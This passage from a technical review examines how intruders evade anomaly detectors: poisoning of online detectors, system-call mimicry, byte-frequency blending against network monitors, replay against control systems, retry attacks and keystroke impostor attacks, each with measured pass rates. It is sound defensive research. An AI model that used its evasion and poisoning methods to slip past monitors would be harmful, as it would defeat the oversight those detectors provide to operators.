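They also asked how the defender should set p. One might expect the better filter to get a gradually larger share as its lead grows. In their basic model, the answer is instead either an even toss or no randomisation at all. If β is the weight that the defender gives to confusing the attacker, and 1 − β the weight given to ordinary accuracy, an even toss is best when

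β · Δ > (1 − β) · (difference between the two filters' error rates)

and otherwise the defender should always use the better filter. When they modelled the attacks themselves, targeted attacks favoured the even toss, and indiscriminate ones usually favoured the better filter.

Madani (2021), in *Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Influence*, proposes both a randomised detector and a search method for attacking such detectors. The detector is for a wireless network of small devices, in which a receiver checks a sender's identity by the strength of its signal. The search tries different transmission powers and uses the results to find one that passes with a chosen probability, rather than one that always passes. Because the detector makes a new random choice each time, the attacker can't be certain of the outcome of any single attempt. But the acceptance probabilities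 stay the same between attempts, so the attacker can learn them with enough attempts.

An intruder who watches normal use may not need to search. Randomising between two filters creates doubt only about the messages on which they disagree, and a message that both accept gets through every time. In the office account, the rule for Λ = 4 does not randomise its decision on A or B, the first two events that anyone watching the employee would learn.

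## What changes when the intruder must act many times

All the pass rates so far are for a detector that classifies each event separately. El-Yaniv and Nisenson call this a "single-shot" game and consider it very difficult, because the detector cannot build up statistics about the intruder. They expected better results when the detector has several events from the same source, but did not work them out.

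### Six documents in a row

In the office account, an intruder who only opens documents (A) gets past every hard rule that judges single actions at a 5% tolerance. But if the employee's actions are independent, six in a row are all A with probability 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%. A detector can therefore divide the log into blocks of six and reject every block of six A's. This rule rejects all of this intruder's blocks and stays within a tolerance of 5% per block.

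The tolerance now applies to blocks, so the operator gets fewer false alarms. At 100 actions a day, low-density rejection raises about five a day, and the block rule raises fewer than one.

An intruder may take over in the middle of a block, so El-Yaniv and Nisenson also mention change-point detection, a way to find the moment when one source of events replaces another. Against this intruder, the standard method amounts to counting consecutive A's. An alarm at six in a row, wherever the run starts, would go off in normal use about every 51 actions. An alarm at 17 in a row would go off in normal use about every 14,800 actions, or once in 148 working days. It would still catch the intruder at the seventeenth document, but someone who came to read ten would be gone by then.

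These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each action is independent of the ones before it. If the employee works on documents in the mornings, and nine in ten morning actions are opening one, 53% of morning blocks will consist of six A's. A usable test of sequences must model how actions follow one another as well as how common each one is.

### What a block rule can guarantee

A block of six actions is a single event, one of 5⁶ = 15,625 possible blocks, so the results for the single-decision game still apply. A hard rule on blocks provides no guarantee against an unrestricted intruder, who can pass the rule above with five documents and a message to a colleague.

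Judging actions in blocks helps when the attack requires something unusual. For the intruder who wants files, at least three actions in ten must be downloads. When the detector judges single actions, even the best rule lets this intruder pass 85% of the time. In a block of 20 actions, the intruder must make at least six downloads, which the employee does in only 1.1% of blocks. The detector can reject all such blocks, which reduces the intruder's pass rate to zero however the actions are arranged.

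This is the earlier formula, δ/P(S), with S now standing for the blocks that serve the attack. Longer blocks make P(S) smaller because an average over many actions rarely differs much from its normal value. But if the intruder is patient enough to download only once in ten actions, as the employee does, at least half of all normal blocks serve the attack. The guaranteed rejection rate then cannot exceed 10%, however long the blocks are.

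### How fast the pass rate falls

Stein's lemma, a standard result in information theory, describes an intruder who draws every action independently from the same distribution Q. If the detector knows Q, uses the best test for it and keeps the false alarm rate per sequence at a fixed level, then for long sequences

pass rate after n events ≈ 2^(−n · D(P||Q))

The detector has to accept the employee's typical sequences, in which each event x occurs about n · P(x) times. The right-hand side is roughly the probability that the intruder produces a sequence with those proportions by chance.

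This is the reverse divergence, which was useless as a constraint on single decisions because an intruder can make it infinite by leaving out one event. Over a long sequence, the missing event becomes evidence. Suppose an intruder copies the employee in everything except E, forwarding all mail. The employee goes 299 actions without an E slightly less than 5% of the time, so after three working days the detector can reject a block of 299 actions that lacks one.

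For a less extreme case, take the intruder whose proportions follow P², who opens documents 83% of the time and whom low-density rejection catches on only 0.4% of single actions. A simple rule that counts A's does much better:

| Actions judged together | Rejects if A occurs at least | False alarms per sequence | Intruder's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 times | 1.6% | 45% |
| 50 | 37 times | 2.8% | 3.7% |
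| 100 | 69 times | 4.0% | 0.02% |

D(P||Q) is 0.32 bits for this intruder, so the best test would eventually halve the pass rate with about every three further actions. The rate falls more slowly over a single day, because the employee's own proportions vary and the detector must allow for this variation.

A company seldom knows Q, but Hoeffding's 1965 test doesn't need it. The detector calculates the proportions of the events in the sequence, called its type in information theory, and rejects the sequence if the type's divergence from P exceeds a threshold. With a suitable threshold, the pass rate falls at the same exponential rate as under the best test for whatever Q the intruder uses. El-Yaniv and Nisenson suggest extending their results this way, with types in place of events. For 100 actions in the office account, a 5% false alarm rate puts the threshold at roughly 0.07 bits, while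 the type produced by the intruder who only opens documents diverges from P by 0.74 bits.

### What it costs to match the user

The intruder can counter all these tests by matching the proportions of normal use. If Q equals P, the divergence is zero and the pass rate no longer falls with n. No other test can change this, because any detector rejects an exact copy of the employee's behavior only as often as it rejects the employee's own.

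Matching normal use slows the intruder down. The employee downloads about ten files in a day of 100 actions, and a rule that allows up to 15 has a false alarm rate of 4%. Over 20 days, a limit of about 222 downloads, only 22 above the average, gives about the same false alarm rate. An intruder who works in the employee's place can therefore take about 11 files a day for as long as the access lasts. One who works alongside the employee can take only the surplus, which is five files on a single day but about one a day over the 20 days. The total surplus grows with the square root of the time, so each extra day adds less. These limits do not protect the company from an intruder who needs to forward the mail only once.

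Even if the intruder performs each action in the same proportion as the employee, the order and timing may be wrong. The intruder can get these right by replaying a whole recorded sequence, but a detector that keeps old sequences can recognise the replay, because two independent sequences of 20 actions by the employee agree at every position with a probability of about 6 in 100 million. To avoid repeating a sequence, the intruder has to compose new ones, which requires a model of the employee's behaviour.

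An intruder who replays the employee's actions also achieves only what the employee achieved. Replay is most useful for hiding another action, as when Stuxnet replayed sensor readings to the operators.

### Making recordings stale

Replayed sensor readings are hard to detect. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli explain in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (2014) that readings recorded from a plant in steady state remain statistically correct when an attacker replays them, so they pass an ordinary detector while the attacker sends the plant harmful commands.

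In physical watermarking, which Mo and Sinopoli introduced, the controller adds a small, secret, random signal to its commands. The plant responds to this signal, so genuine readings carry a trace of it. An old recording doesn't match the current signal because it carries the trace of an earlier one.

A stronger watermark exposes a replay in fewer readings but makes the readings vary more. As a simplified example, suppose that readings normally vary with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and that the watermark immediately moves each reading by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. This raises the variance of the readings by 25%. A detector that checks whether the readings follow the secret signal needs about 50 of them to keep both the false alarm rate and the share of replays missed at 5%. With a watermark half as strong, the variance rises by only 6%, but the detector needs about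 180 readings.

The watermark worsens control of the plant all the time, whether or not anyone is attacking it. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) measures this effect with the linear quadratic Gaussian cost, a standard score that penalises both deviations from the desired state and the effort of correcting them. The optimal watermark is the signal with the best trade-off between that cost and detection. Working out this signal normally requires knowing how the plant responds to commands, but *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) gives a procedure for learning it without that knowledge. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) uses delayed feedback instead of added Gaussian noise, with a comparable or better trade-off in the example it analyses.

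A watermark defeats a replayed recording, but an intruder who can read the commands as the controller sends them, and who knows how the plant responds, can calculate readings that contain the right trace. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* finds limitations in the original detector under a different model of the adversary and proposes a scheme with several watermarks. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues describe another active defence, the "moving target", in which the defender changes the system's behaviour so that the intruder's knowledge of the plant goes out of date along with the recordings.

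### When the intruder can simply try again

Repetition works in the intruder's favour when a failed attempt costs nothing. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, then

chance that at least one of k attempts passes = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an intruder needs only one accepted event and can keep trying after alarms, a 5% pass rate per attempt gives a 51% chance of success after 14 attempts and 95% after 59. If the attack needs k accepted events and the first alarm ends it, the chance of success is p^k, where p is the pass rate per event. Even with a 95% pass rate, the chance of getting through 20 events is only 36%. The operator's response to an alarm can therefore matter as much as the detector.

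The best randomised rule let an intruder at least 4 bits from normal use pass 42% of the time on one attempt. Over five attempts, that intruder passes at least once 94% of the time. Locking the account at the first alarm would keep the intruder's chance of passing at 42%, but with a 5% tolerance it would also lock out the employee about five times a day.

An intruder gains nothing by repeating a rejected event against a hard rule that stays the same. In *Quantifying the Vulnerability of Anomaly Detection Implementations to Nondeterminism-based Attacks*, Ahmed and Neamtiu studied what happens when the rule changes. Many detectors make random choices during training, so restarting one can change its decisions even on identical data. An intruder who keeps sending the same input may eventually encounter a version that accepts it.

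Ahmed and Neamtiu ran 68,190 experiments with four common algorithms, three software toolkits and 55 data sets. They counted the anomalies that a detector first caught and later accepted, and they considered three situations in which this could happen.

The simplest case is a restart of the detector with the same settings. With the isolation forest in the scikit-learn toolkit, which looks for points that a few random cuts separate from the rest, an average of 4.4% of anomalies became acceptable after one restart. With Matlab's one-class support vector machine, the figure was 17%. In the worst data set for the isolation forest, 24% of anomalies got through after a typical restart, and 70% got through at least once in 50 restarts. If each anomaly had an independent 24% chance at every restart, practically all would have got through at least once. But 30% never did, which suggests that retries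 mostly help inputs near the boundary.

The defender may also switch to faster settings under heavy load. Halving the number of random trees in the isolation forest and using smaller samples cut the running time by half, but raised the share of anomalies that passed after a restart from 4.4% to 5.7%. An attacker can create heavy load at any time by buying a flood of traffic for around $5 to $20 an hour.

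Changing the toolkit had the largest effects. The isolation forest in R missed 17.6% of the anomalies that the scikit-learn version had caught. The one-class support vector machine in Matlab missed more than 80% of those its scikit-learn version had caught, although Ahmed and Neamtiu had matched the settings that the toolkits shared. For the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the area around a point is with the areas around its neighbours, the change was less than 1%.

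These experiments reran detectors on stored data, and nobody attacked a working system. The threat model also assumes that retries carry no penalty. That is realistic for a web service that permits thousands of queries an hour, but less so for a login that locks after a few failures.

Tuning the isolation forest for each data set reduced the 4.4% to 1.4%. On one data set, increasing the number of trees from 50 to 500 lowered the average number of changed decisions from 11.3 to 2.8, but took ten times as long to run. An operator could also fix the random choices so that every restart on the same data gives the same detector, but a patient intruder can then learn those choices.

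### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Normal behaviour changes, so many detectors update themselves from the events they accept. An intruder can exploit this by sending a series of acceptable events that slowly shift what the detector treats as normal. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far such poisoning can shift a simple detector that stores n examples, takes their average as its centre, and rejects anything farther than a fixed radius from that centre. Kloft and Laskov assume that the stored examples are clean at the start and that the intruder knows the state of the detector throughout.

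The best poisoned event lies on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack that the intruder eventually wants to make. Each one drags the centre a little that way. After i poisoned events, the limits on how far the centre moves, measured in radii, are:

| Situation | Limit on the displacement |
|---|---|
| Intruder supplies all new events; detector never forgets | ln(1 + i/n) |
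| Intruder supplies all new events; detector keeps a fixed memory of n | i/n |
| Fixed memory; intruder supplies a share ν of new events | ν/(1 − ν) on average, for any i |

With n = 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 events if the detector keeps every example, but only 3,000 if it stores a fixed number. However, a detector that keeps every example can hardly adapt to legitimate change either. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored example most similar to each new one, which keeps the examples varied. In simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned events, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions.

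The last row of the table is much better for the defender. A poisoned event always lies one radius ahead of the centre. Once the centre has moved a distance D from its starting point, a normal event lies D behind it on average. The two pulls balance when

ν · 1 = (1 − ν) · D

which gives the limit in the table. With 5% of the events, the intruder can move the centre by about 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it by D, the intruder needs a share of at least D/(1 + D).

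This calculation assumes that the detector goes on accepting all normal events. In reality it begins to reject some as the centre moves, and so loses part of what was holding it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second safeguard, which is to stop the updates and restore a safe state if the false alarm rate exceeds a cap, α. The limit becomes

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is about 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before.

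The results were tested on web requests recorded over ten days at a research institute, with 20 real exploits as the attacks. When the intruder supplied all the new data, overwriting between 2% and 35% of the 250 stored requests was enough to get an exploit accepted. The exploits were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the centre didn't have to move far. When normal requests continued to arrive, the formula predicted that the intruder would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Simulated attacks matched the predictions. For an exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

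Kloft and Laskov point out that supplying so much of a busy website's traffic could be prohibitively expensive. In the office account, the intruder could reach a 15% share with only about 18 actions a day alongside the employee's 100.

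## Testing program and network monitors against imitation

The calculations so far require a list of possible events and the probability of each one. For a monitor that watches running programs or network packets, there are far too many possible sequences to list this way, so testers usually have to search for the intruder's best attack. Researchers call such a test adaptive because the attack changes to suit the detector.

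### What an adaptive test contains

An adaptive test has four parts:

1. A goal that the attack must achieve, so that harmless activity doesn't count as a success when the detector accepts it.
2. A statement of what the attacker knows about the detector and about normal use.
3. A search for the least detectable way to reach the goal, which the tester repeats for each new detector.
4. A trial of the unmodified attack. If the detector misses that too, the tester has learned nothing about imitation.

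If a search finds an attack that gets past the monitor 60% of the time, and a real intruder could carry it out, the worst-case pass rate is at least 60%. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because a better search might have found an attack. It puts an upper limit on the pass rate only if it covered every attack the intruder could use.

### A monitor that learned short runs of calls

Wagner and Soto ran this kind of exhaustive search in 2002. They tested pH, which learns the short runs of system calls a program makes in normal use and counts later runs it doesn't recognise. They picked it because it was the only working detector of its kind whose source code they could get.

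They described the problem with two sets. A contains every sequence of calls that the detector accepts without an alarm, and M contains every sequence that achieves the attacker's goal. An undetectable attack exists exactly when

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

that is, when at least one sequence belongs to both. A simple machine with a finite number of states can represent each set, so a computer can check the whole overlap. In their experiments this took less than a second. The attacker in the test knows how the detector works, which runs it learned, and which calls the program has just made when the attack begins.

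Wagner and Soto trained pH for two days on a file server that was handling hundreds of large downloads. They confirmed that it detected an ordinary, published attack on that server. Their first search found no version of the attack that pH would miss, because the attack needed three system calls that no sequence accepted by pH could reach.

They got around this by changing the attack's goal from opening an interactive session to adding a hidden administrator account, which takes only eight calls. This time the search found an accepted sequence of about 135 calls, in which those eight add the account and the rest have no effect. The sequence contained no unfamiliar run of calls, so the detector would have missed it at any threshold.

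This result occurs because pH learns the order of calls but not their arguments or whether they succeed, so a failed call looks the same as one that has an effect. The first search also shows how much the outcome depends on M. It correctly proved that one version of the attack would always cause a mismatch, but the proof no longer applied after a small change to the attacker's plan.

Wagner and Soto never built the altered attack or ran it against a protected machine. They checked the sequence with stide, a stricter detector related to pH, and stide accepted it. They tested one attack on one program and didn't measure how well an outsider could predict the runs that a particular server's detector had learned. They concluded that the risk was real but could not say how large it was.

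### A blind spot in the length of the window

In *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) derived an attack from a weakness in the detector stide. Stide checks system calls in a window of fixed length, often six, so it can miss a new sequence if every window-length part of it is familiar.

For example, suppose a program in normal use sometimes makes the calls open, read, write and at other times read, write, close, but never open, read, write, close. A detector with a window of three calls accepts that four-call sequence because both three-call sequences within it occur in normal use, but a detector with a window of four would flag it.

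An attacker who knows the window length and the program's normal behaviour can aim for sequences that are new only over stretches longer than the window. Tan and colleagues altered common attacks in this way until stide no longer detected them. Like Wagner and Soto's independent work, this shows that one type of detector has this blind spot, but it doesn't establish how many real attacks an intruder could alter.

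The obvious defense is a longer window. The next version of pH used runs of nine calls, and Wagner and Soto thought this might help but did not test it. A longer window removes some sequences from A, but the detector must be trained on many more runs before it stops raising false alarms.

### Network packets with normal byte frequencies

Network monitors have a similar weakness if they keep too little information about each packet. PAYL, the predecessor of Anagram, learns how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in normal packets of a given length, so rearranging a packet's bytes can change its meaning without changing its score.

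*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) tested the detector PAYL against an attacker who knows its algorithm and controls a computer that already exchanges traffic with the target. The attacker watches that traffic, builds a copy of PAYL's profile, and then re-encodes and pads the attack to match it.

The detector learned from 14 days of web traffic at a university department, about 4.4 million packets. The attacker's profile settled after 8 to 14 packets of the right length. It was less accurate than the detector's own, but the attack only had to resemble normal traffic closely enough to stay under the threshold.

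For comparison, the researchers also disguised the attack with an older tool that only adds padding. PAYL caught every attack of that kind, even with a threshold that rejects just one normal packet in 10,000. The blended attack got through at every setting they tried, although a stricter threshold forced the attacker to spread it over more packets:

| Packet length, in bytes | Lowest score with the older tool | Threshold at 0.01% false alarms | Blended packets needed | Threshold at 10% false alarms | Blended packets needed |
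|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 418 | 872 | 167 | 5 | 61 | 17 |
| 730 | 652 | 245 | 2 | 64 | 5 |
| 1,460 | 355 | 243 | 1 | 75 | 3 |

If an operator accepted a thousand times as many false alarms, the attacker would have to send three large packets instead of one. The table uses the better of two encoding methods. The other method failed with the shortest packets and the strictest threshold.

Fogla and colleagues also tested a version of PAYL that counts pairs of neighbouring bytes, which records some of their order. Blended attacks scored higher on it, but so did normal packets, so the threshold had to rise. Across the 12 combinations of packet length and false alarm rate, the attacker needed more packets than before in three, fewer in four and the same number in five.

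These results come from one attack and one department's traffic, and they assume the attacker already has a foothold. Fogla and colleagues note that a detector might still catch the attack if it examines what a packet's contents mean or whether they include program code.

Later in 2006, in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee studied how hard it is to find a good disguise against payload detectors in general. They proved that finding the disguise closest to normal traffic is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. But an attacker needs only a disguise that passes, and Fogla and Lee also showed that standard solvers can find near-optimal ones.

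### Richer models of a program

Wagner and Soto advised designers to check the arguments of each call, which specify such things as the file to open, and to note which calls fail. They also recommended keeping the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. Several groups had tried ideas of this kind by the time of a critical review by Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*:

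| What the detector also checks | What this ruled out | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| The place in the program that makes each call (Sekar and colleagues, 2001) | Simple attacks that make calls from foreign code | Harder attacks that go through the program's own code |
| The chain of functions in progress (Feng and colleagues, 2003) | The attacks Wagner had described, and one that falsifies part of the chain | Attacks that reproduce the expected chain |
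| The arguments of each call (Kruegel and colleagues, 2003) | Wagner and Soto's sequence, whose padding had odd arguments | Attacks with ordinary arguments |
| The chain of functions, compared with a model derived from the program's code (Giffin and colleagues, 2004) | Most sequences that the program could never produce | Attacks that use the program as written |

Each addition shrank A, the set of accepted sequences, and made imitation harder but not impossible. In 2005 Kruegel and colleagues published an automated attack that, according to Fogla and colleagues, could evade most detectors based on system calls. The argument checker caught Wagner and Soto's sequence, but they had composed it for a detector that ignores arguments, so this is little evidence that the checker would catch an attacker who knows it checks them.

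Richer models also raise more false alarms. The original method records pairs of calls at each distance within its window, so with 50 kinds of call and a window of six there are about 6 × 50² = 15,000 possible pairs. Adding the chain of functions makes the number far larger, and legitimate use will produce combinations missing from the examples a detector learned from. Inoue and Somayaji found that published false alarm rates roughly followed the number of combinations, though they could compare the two only loosely.

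A model derived from the program's code accepts everything the code allows, so legitimate use practically never sets off an alarm. For the same reason, it accepts attacks that misuse the program's existing functions. One early attack used an existing feature of a mail program to overwrite files. Inoue and Somayaji judged that a model of this type could have caught only one of the successful attacks in the 1996 paper that introduced system-call monitoring. That was also the only one that an attacker could plausibly have disguised by imitation.

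A detector that learns from behaviour has the advantage that it can reveal a backdoor that was present during training, as long as nobody used it then. Somayaji and Forrest showed this with a backdoor in a remote-login program.

Inoue and Somayaji concluded that researchers had paid too much attention to imitation, and recommended combining several simple learned profiles. Their count of old attacks supports an average-case argument, since an intruder facing a learned detector can choose imitation more often than attackers did in 1996. However, their objection to models derived from code also holds in the worst case. If the intruder's possible attacks include misuse of existing functions, a detector that blocks every imitation but accepts that misuse still has a worst-case pass rate of 100%.

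### Newer detectors and a borrowed attack

Many recent program monitors examine a provenance graph, a record of which programs started which others and which files and connections each one used. The graph covers a whole machine over hours or days, so it gives far more context than a run of six calls. *SoK* (2026), a review of such systems, cites a study in which attacks that imitated normal use evaded every graph-based detector tested and still achieved the same result. It also notes that most designers of these detectors state only what an attacker can't do to the logs, for example by assuming that nobody can alter them.

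The best-known test is an attack that Goyal and colleagues published in 2023. It adds normal-looking activity around the malicious part of the graph, so that a malicious program's surroundings resemble those of a harmless one. *ProvAgent* (2026) lists StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector among the detectors that proved highly vulnerable to it.

Designers of newer detectors have reused the published attack to support claims of robustness. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) tests SHIELD, a detector that uses a large language model to examine suspicious activity. Adding 4,000 false events reduced the malicious items SHIELD found from 15 to 14 and increased its false alarms from none to three. The attack could attach events to only 161 items in that data set, so 4,000 was a large number. ProvAgent's designers used the same data set and report stable results. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026),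 adding 1,000 to 5,000 events modestly lowered another detector's overall accuracy but did not hide the malicious behaviour.

These tests have a goal and an unmodified attack for comparison, but they don't search for disguises that would evade the new detector. Goyal and colleagues designed the disguise for detectors that compare the general make-up of a program's surroundings. ProvAgent learns what each program or user normally does, so its designers argue that adding activity unusual for that program or user makes an attack more conspicuous. This is a good reason to expect the old disguise to fail, but an adaptive attacker would add activity that is normal for that program or user, and the tests don't measure how often such an attack would go undetected.

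Each of these results is therefore still an average-case figure, though from a harder test than one with no imitation at all.

### Altered records that no real traffic could produce

Tests of learned network detectors often give the attacker impossible powers. The input to these detectors is usually a flow record, which summarizes one connection with entries such as its duration and the number of packets and bytes. Many testers change these entries directly, without sending any traffic.

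Suppose a connection carries 5,000 bytes in 10 packets, so its record lists an average of 500 bytes per packet. A test program may get the detector to accept the record by changing only the average to 200. No real connection could produce that record, because the other two entries determine the average. The altered record reveals a weakness in the learned model, but it does not raise the lower limit on the worst-case pass rate.

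Several recent papers acknowledge that altering records can make them inconsistent. All five attacks in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) can have this effect. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri (2026) treats altered flow records as evidence about the model only, and uses genuine, unmodified flows in a separate experiment. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a single alteration that works on many records. It reports that no earlier attack of this kind on an intrusion detector had respected the exact arithmetic between entries. Its own attack does so by recalculating the entries that depend on others.

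*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) comes closer to an observing intruder. It moves each attack record x part of the way towards μ, the average of the normal records:

altered record = (1 − ε) · x + ε · μ

The test lets only some entries change and keeps them within plausible limits, but real traffic may still be unable to produce the result. At ε = 1, all attacks have the same values in those entries. The average of normal traffic may also be unusual. If half of normal connections carry 1 kilobyte and half carry 99, the average is 50, which no normal connection carries. An intruder who had watched the traffic would copy one of the two common sizes.

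A more realistic test changes the traffic itself. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises four conditions set by Pierazzi and colleagues: the attacker must be able to make the change, the attack must still work afterwards, the change must survive the detector's processing, and the result must look plausible. Changing real traffic to improve one entry in a record also alters other entries, so tests that change only the records tend to overstate an attacker's success.

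Realistic limits on the attacker do not remove the threat. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that can modify only outgoing packets, at the moment of sending. Its evasion rate was at least 64.2% against most of the detectors tested. Other attacks avoid querying the target, but they need data that resembles the victim's traffic, which an intruder who has watched normal use may have.

Many of these experiments concern detectors trained on both attacks and normal traffic. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) deals with a one-class detector, which is trained on normal traffic alone. The detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. The trained autoencoder reconstructs normal records well, so the detector rejects records with a large reconstruction error.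 The paper cites several studies that found such detectors open to manipulation. Because their training includes no attacks, it does not ensure that attacks produce a large error.

*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) asks testers to state whether their changes preserve the relations between entries, whether they alter traffic or only records, and what the attacker knows about the detector. Those details let a reader tell whether a high evasion rate applies to a real intruder.

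*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out that most defences have been tested only against particular attacks, so a low evasion rate does not guarantee that they will resist others. A certificate would provide a guarantee by proving that no change within stated limits can alter the detector's decision. The paper argues that those limits should cover only the entries an attacker controls. Like Wagner and Soto's exhaustive search, such a certificate holds only for the set of changes it describes.

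### Fraud detectors

In fraud detection it is often easier to say what the attacker can change. *FraudBench* (2026), a set of tests for lending models, assumes that a borrower can misstate income or choose the amount, purpose and term of a loan, but can't edit a credit bureau's records. It compares three attack protocols. Protocol A ignores these limits, Protocol B runs the same unrestricted attack and then discards impossible results, and Protocol C applies the limits at every step of the search.

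The difference between protocols B and C matters most. Suppose an unrestricted attack gets 90 of 100 fraudulent applications approved, but 85 of those depend on changing the credit record, which the borrower can't do. Protocol B would discard those 85 and report a pass rate of 5%. A search restricted to what the borrower writes on the form might get 40 approved, because it would try realistic changes that the unrestricted attack left untried. Filtering the results afterwards can therefore make a detector look much safer than it is.

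*FRAUD-RLA* (2025) finds that the limits used to test image classifiers don't suit payment cards. An attack on an image classifier usually has to be a change too small for a person to notice, so testers limit its size. A card thief has no original payment to stay close to and can choose any amount the bank will accept. The thief is limited by what they can't control or don't know, such as fixed details of the card and the totals the bank calculates from the card's past payments.

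Testers also often let the attacker try many inputs but count only the final one. For a card thief, every attempt is a real payment. If the first nine fail while the thief is learning and the next eleven succeed, the pass rate is 55%, but a test that counted only the last eleven would give 100%.

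## Testing behavioural authentication against impostors who have watched the user

Behavioural authentication checks who someone is by how they type, swipe, move a mouse or walk. Some banks use it in addition to a password because customers don't have to do anything extra. To get past it, an impostor has to move like the user or feed the system data that looks like the user's.

### From keystrokes to a score

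Three years before their first paper on the game between detector and adversary, El-Yaniv and Nisenson helped to build a detector that recognises typists. Nisenson, Yariv and colleagues (2003), in *Towards Behaviometric Security Systems*, wanted it to run throughout a working session and to cope with any text. It works like this:

1. Record every press and release of a key. A keyboard with 104 keys has 208 such events.
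2. Measure the time between each event and the next, and round it to one of about a hundred typical lengths.
3. Give the resulting sequence of symbols to a program based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which stores the phrases it meets and counts how each one continues. The counts give a probability for any new sequence.
4. Score a new sample by its improbability per symbol:

score = −log₂(probability of the sample) / number of symbols

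5. Reject the sample if its score is above a threshold, set just high enough to accept the least typical of the user's training samples.

This is low-density rejection applied to sequences, so it favours an impostor who keeps to the user's commonest phrases and usual rhythm.

Nisenson and colleagues tested their detector on five users and 30 "attackers", whose typing they cut into samples of 100 keystrokes. On average, the detector rejected 5.3% of a user's own samples and accepted 1.1% of the attackers'. For the worst-protected user, who had supplied only 548 keystrokes, it accepted 3% of the attackers' samples. Nisenson and colleagues call this a proof of concept because they had few users and recorded each in a single session.

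A password check is simpler because the text never changes. An eight-character password gives 15 timings: how long the typist holds each of the eight keys, and the seven intervals between one key press and the next. A common detector, the scaled Manhattan distance, compares each timing t with the user's average m and divides the difference by the user's typical deviation d:

score = Σ |t − m| / d

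The user's own attempts score about 15, since each of the 15 terms averages about 1. An impostor who matched all 15 of the user's averages exactly would score 0, and the detector would always accept them. A less exact impostor can deviate from those averages about as much as the user does and still be accepted.

Touch detectors turn each swipe into a list of numbers, such as its length, duration, speed and pressure. Gait detectors usually take readings from a phone's motion sensor, divide them into steps and record the acceleration at each stage of a step.

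### The zero-effort test

The 30 attackers in the typing study answered questions, copied a line from *Hamlet* and typed whatever else they liked. Nobody asked them to imitate anyone. Researchers call this a zero-effort test, and most studies of behavioural authentication use one.

Studies of behavioural authentication usually report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects the user as often as it accepts an impostor. An equal error rate of 10% means a 10% false alarm rate and a 10% average-case pass rate against impostors who aren't trying to imitate the user.

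The figure is often too low even as a measure of zero-effort impostors. *Common Evaluation Pitfalls in Touch-Based Authentication Systems* (Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies of touch behaviour and found that 80% had trained the detector on data from the same people who later played the impostors. A real system rarely has data from its attacker beforehand. In the paper's tests on 31 days of swipes from 470 people, this mistake changed the average equal error rate by about 2.6 percentage points. Picking training swipes at random from the whole record, including days after the ones under test, changed it by 3.8 points. In one common set-up, several such choices together changed it by 8.9 points, about as much as many of the error rates that researchers report.

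### Impostors who know only how people in general behave

An impostor can do better than a zero-effort attack without ever observing the victim. In 2011 Serwadda and colleagues published the MasterKey attack, which used typing data from more than 3,000 people. It first tries the average timing of everyone except the victim, then moves away from that average in steps. *K-means++ vs. Behavioral Biometrics*, by Negi, Sharma and colleagues, reports that the first guess broke into the accounts of roughly 5% to 30% of users, but hundreds of guesses did not break into a majority of accounts. In a later study, Serwadda and Phoha raised the average equal error rates of three good typing detectors by between 28% and 84%. A rate of 10%, for example, would become about 13% to 18%.

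Negi and colleagues thought people's typing styles fall into a fairly small number of groups, and designed an attack to try styles from each group quickly. The attacker knows the password and has collected recordings of other people typing it. The attack also starts with the average of these recordings. If that fails, it picks one of the recordings at random, favouring those far from everything it has already tried.

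A less demanding version doesn't need those recordings. For the password "mustang", it takes the timing of "mu" from people typing words such as "mutter" and "mumble", and does the same for the other letter pairs. It fits a simple statistical model to each pair's timings, generates 20,000 artificial ways of typing the password, and searches among them.

The main test used nearly 600 people, who each typed five common passwords 100 times. The table shows the share of users whose detector accepted at least one try, averaged over the passwords:

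| Detector and equal error rate | Attack | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance, 9.7% | MasterKey | 27% | 35% | 44% |
| | Recordings of the password | 27% | 52% | 84% |
| | Artificial samples | 26% | 37% | 57% |
| Random forest, 6.7% | MasterKey | 2% | 12% | 27% |
| | Recordings of the password | 2% | 41% | 78% |
| | Artificial samples | 2% | 31% | 56% |

The Manhattan detector learns only from the user and has no information about what is common among other people, so it accepts the average typist whenever the user types in an average way. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, also trained on samples from other people and learned to reject the average typist. This is the clearest benefit of training on impostors, but most of it disappears over 50 tries.

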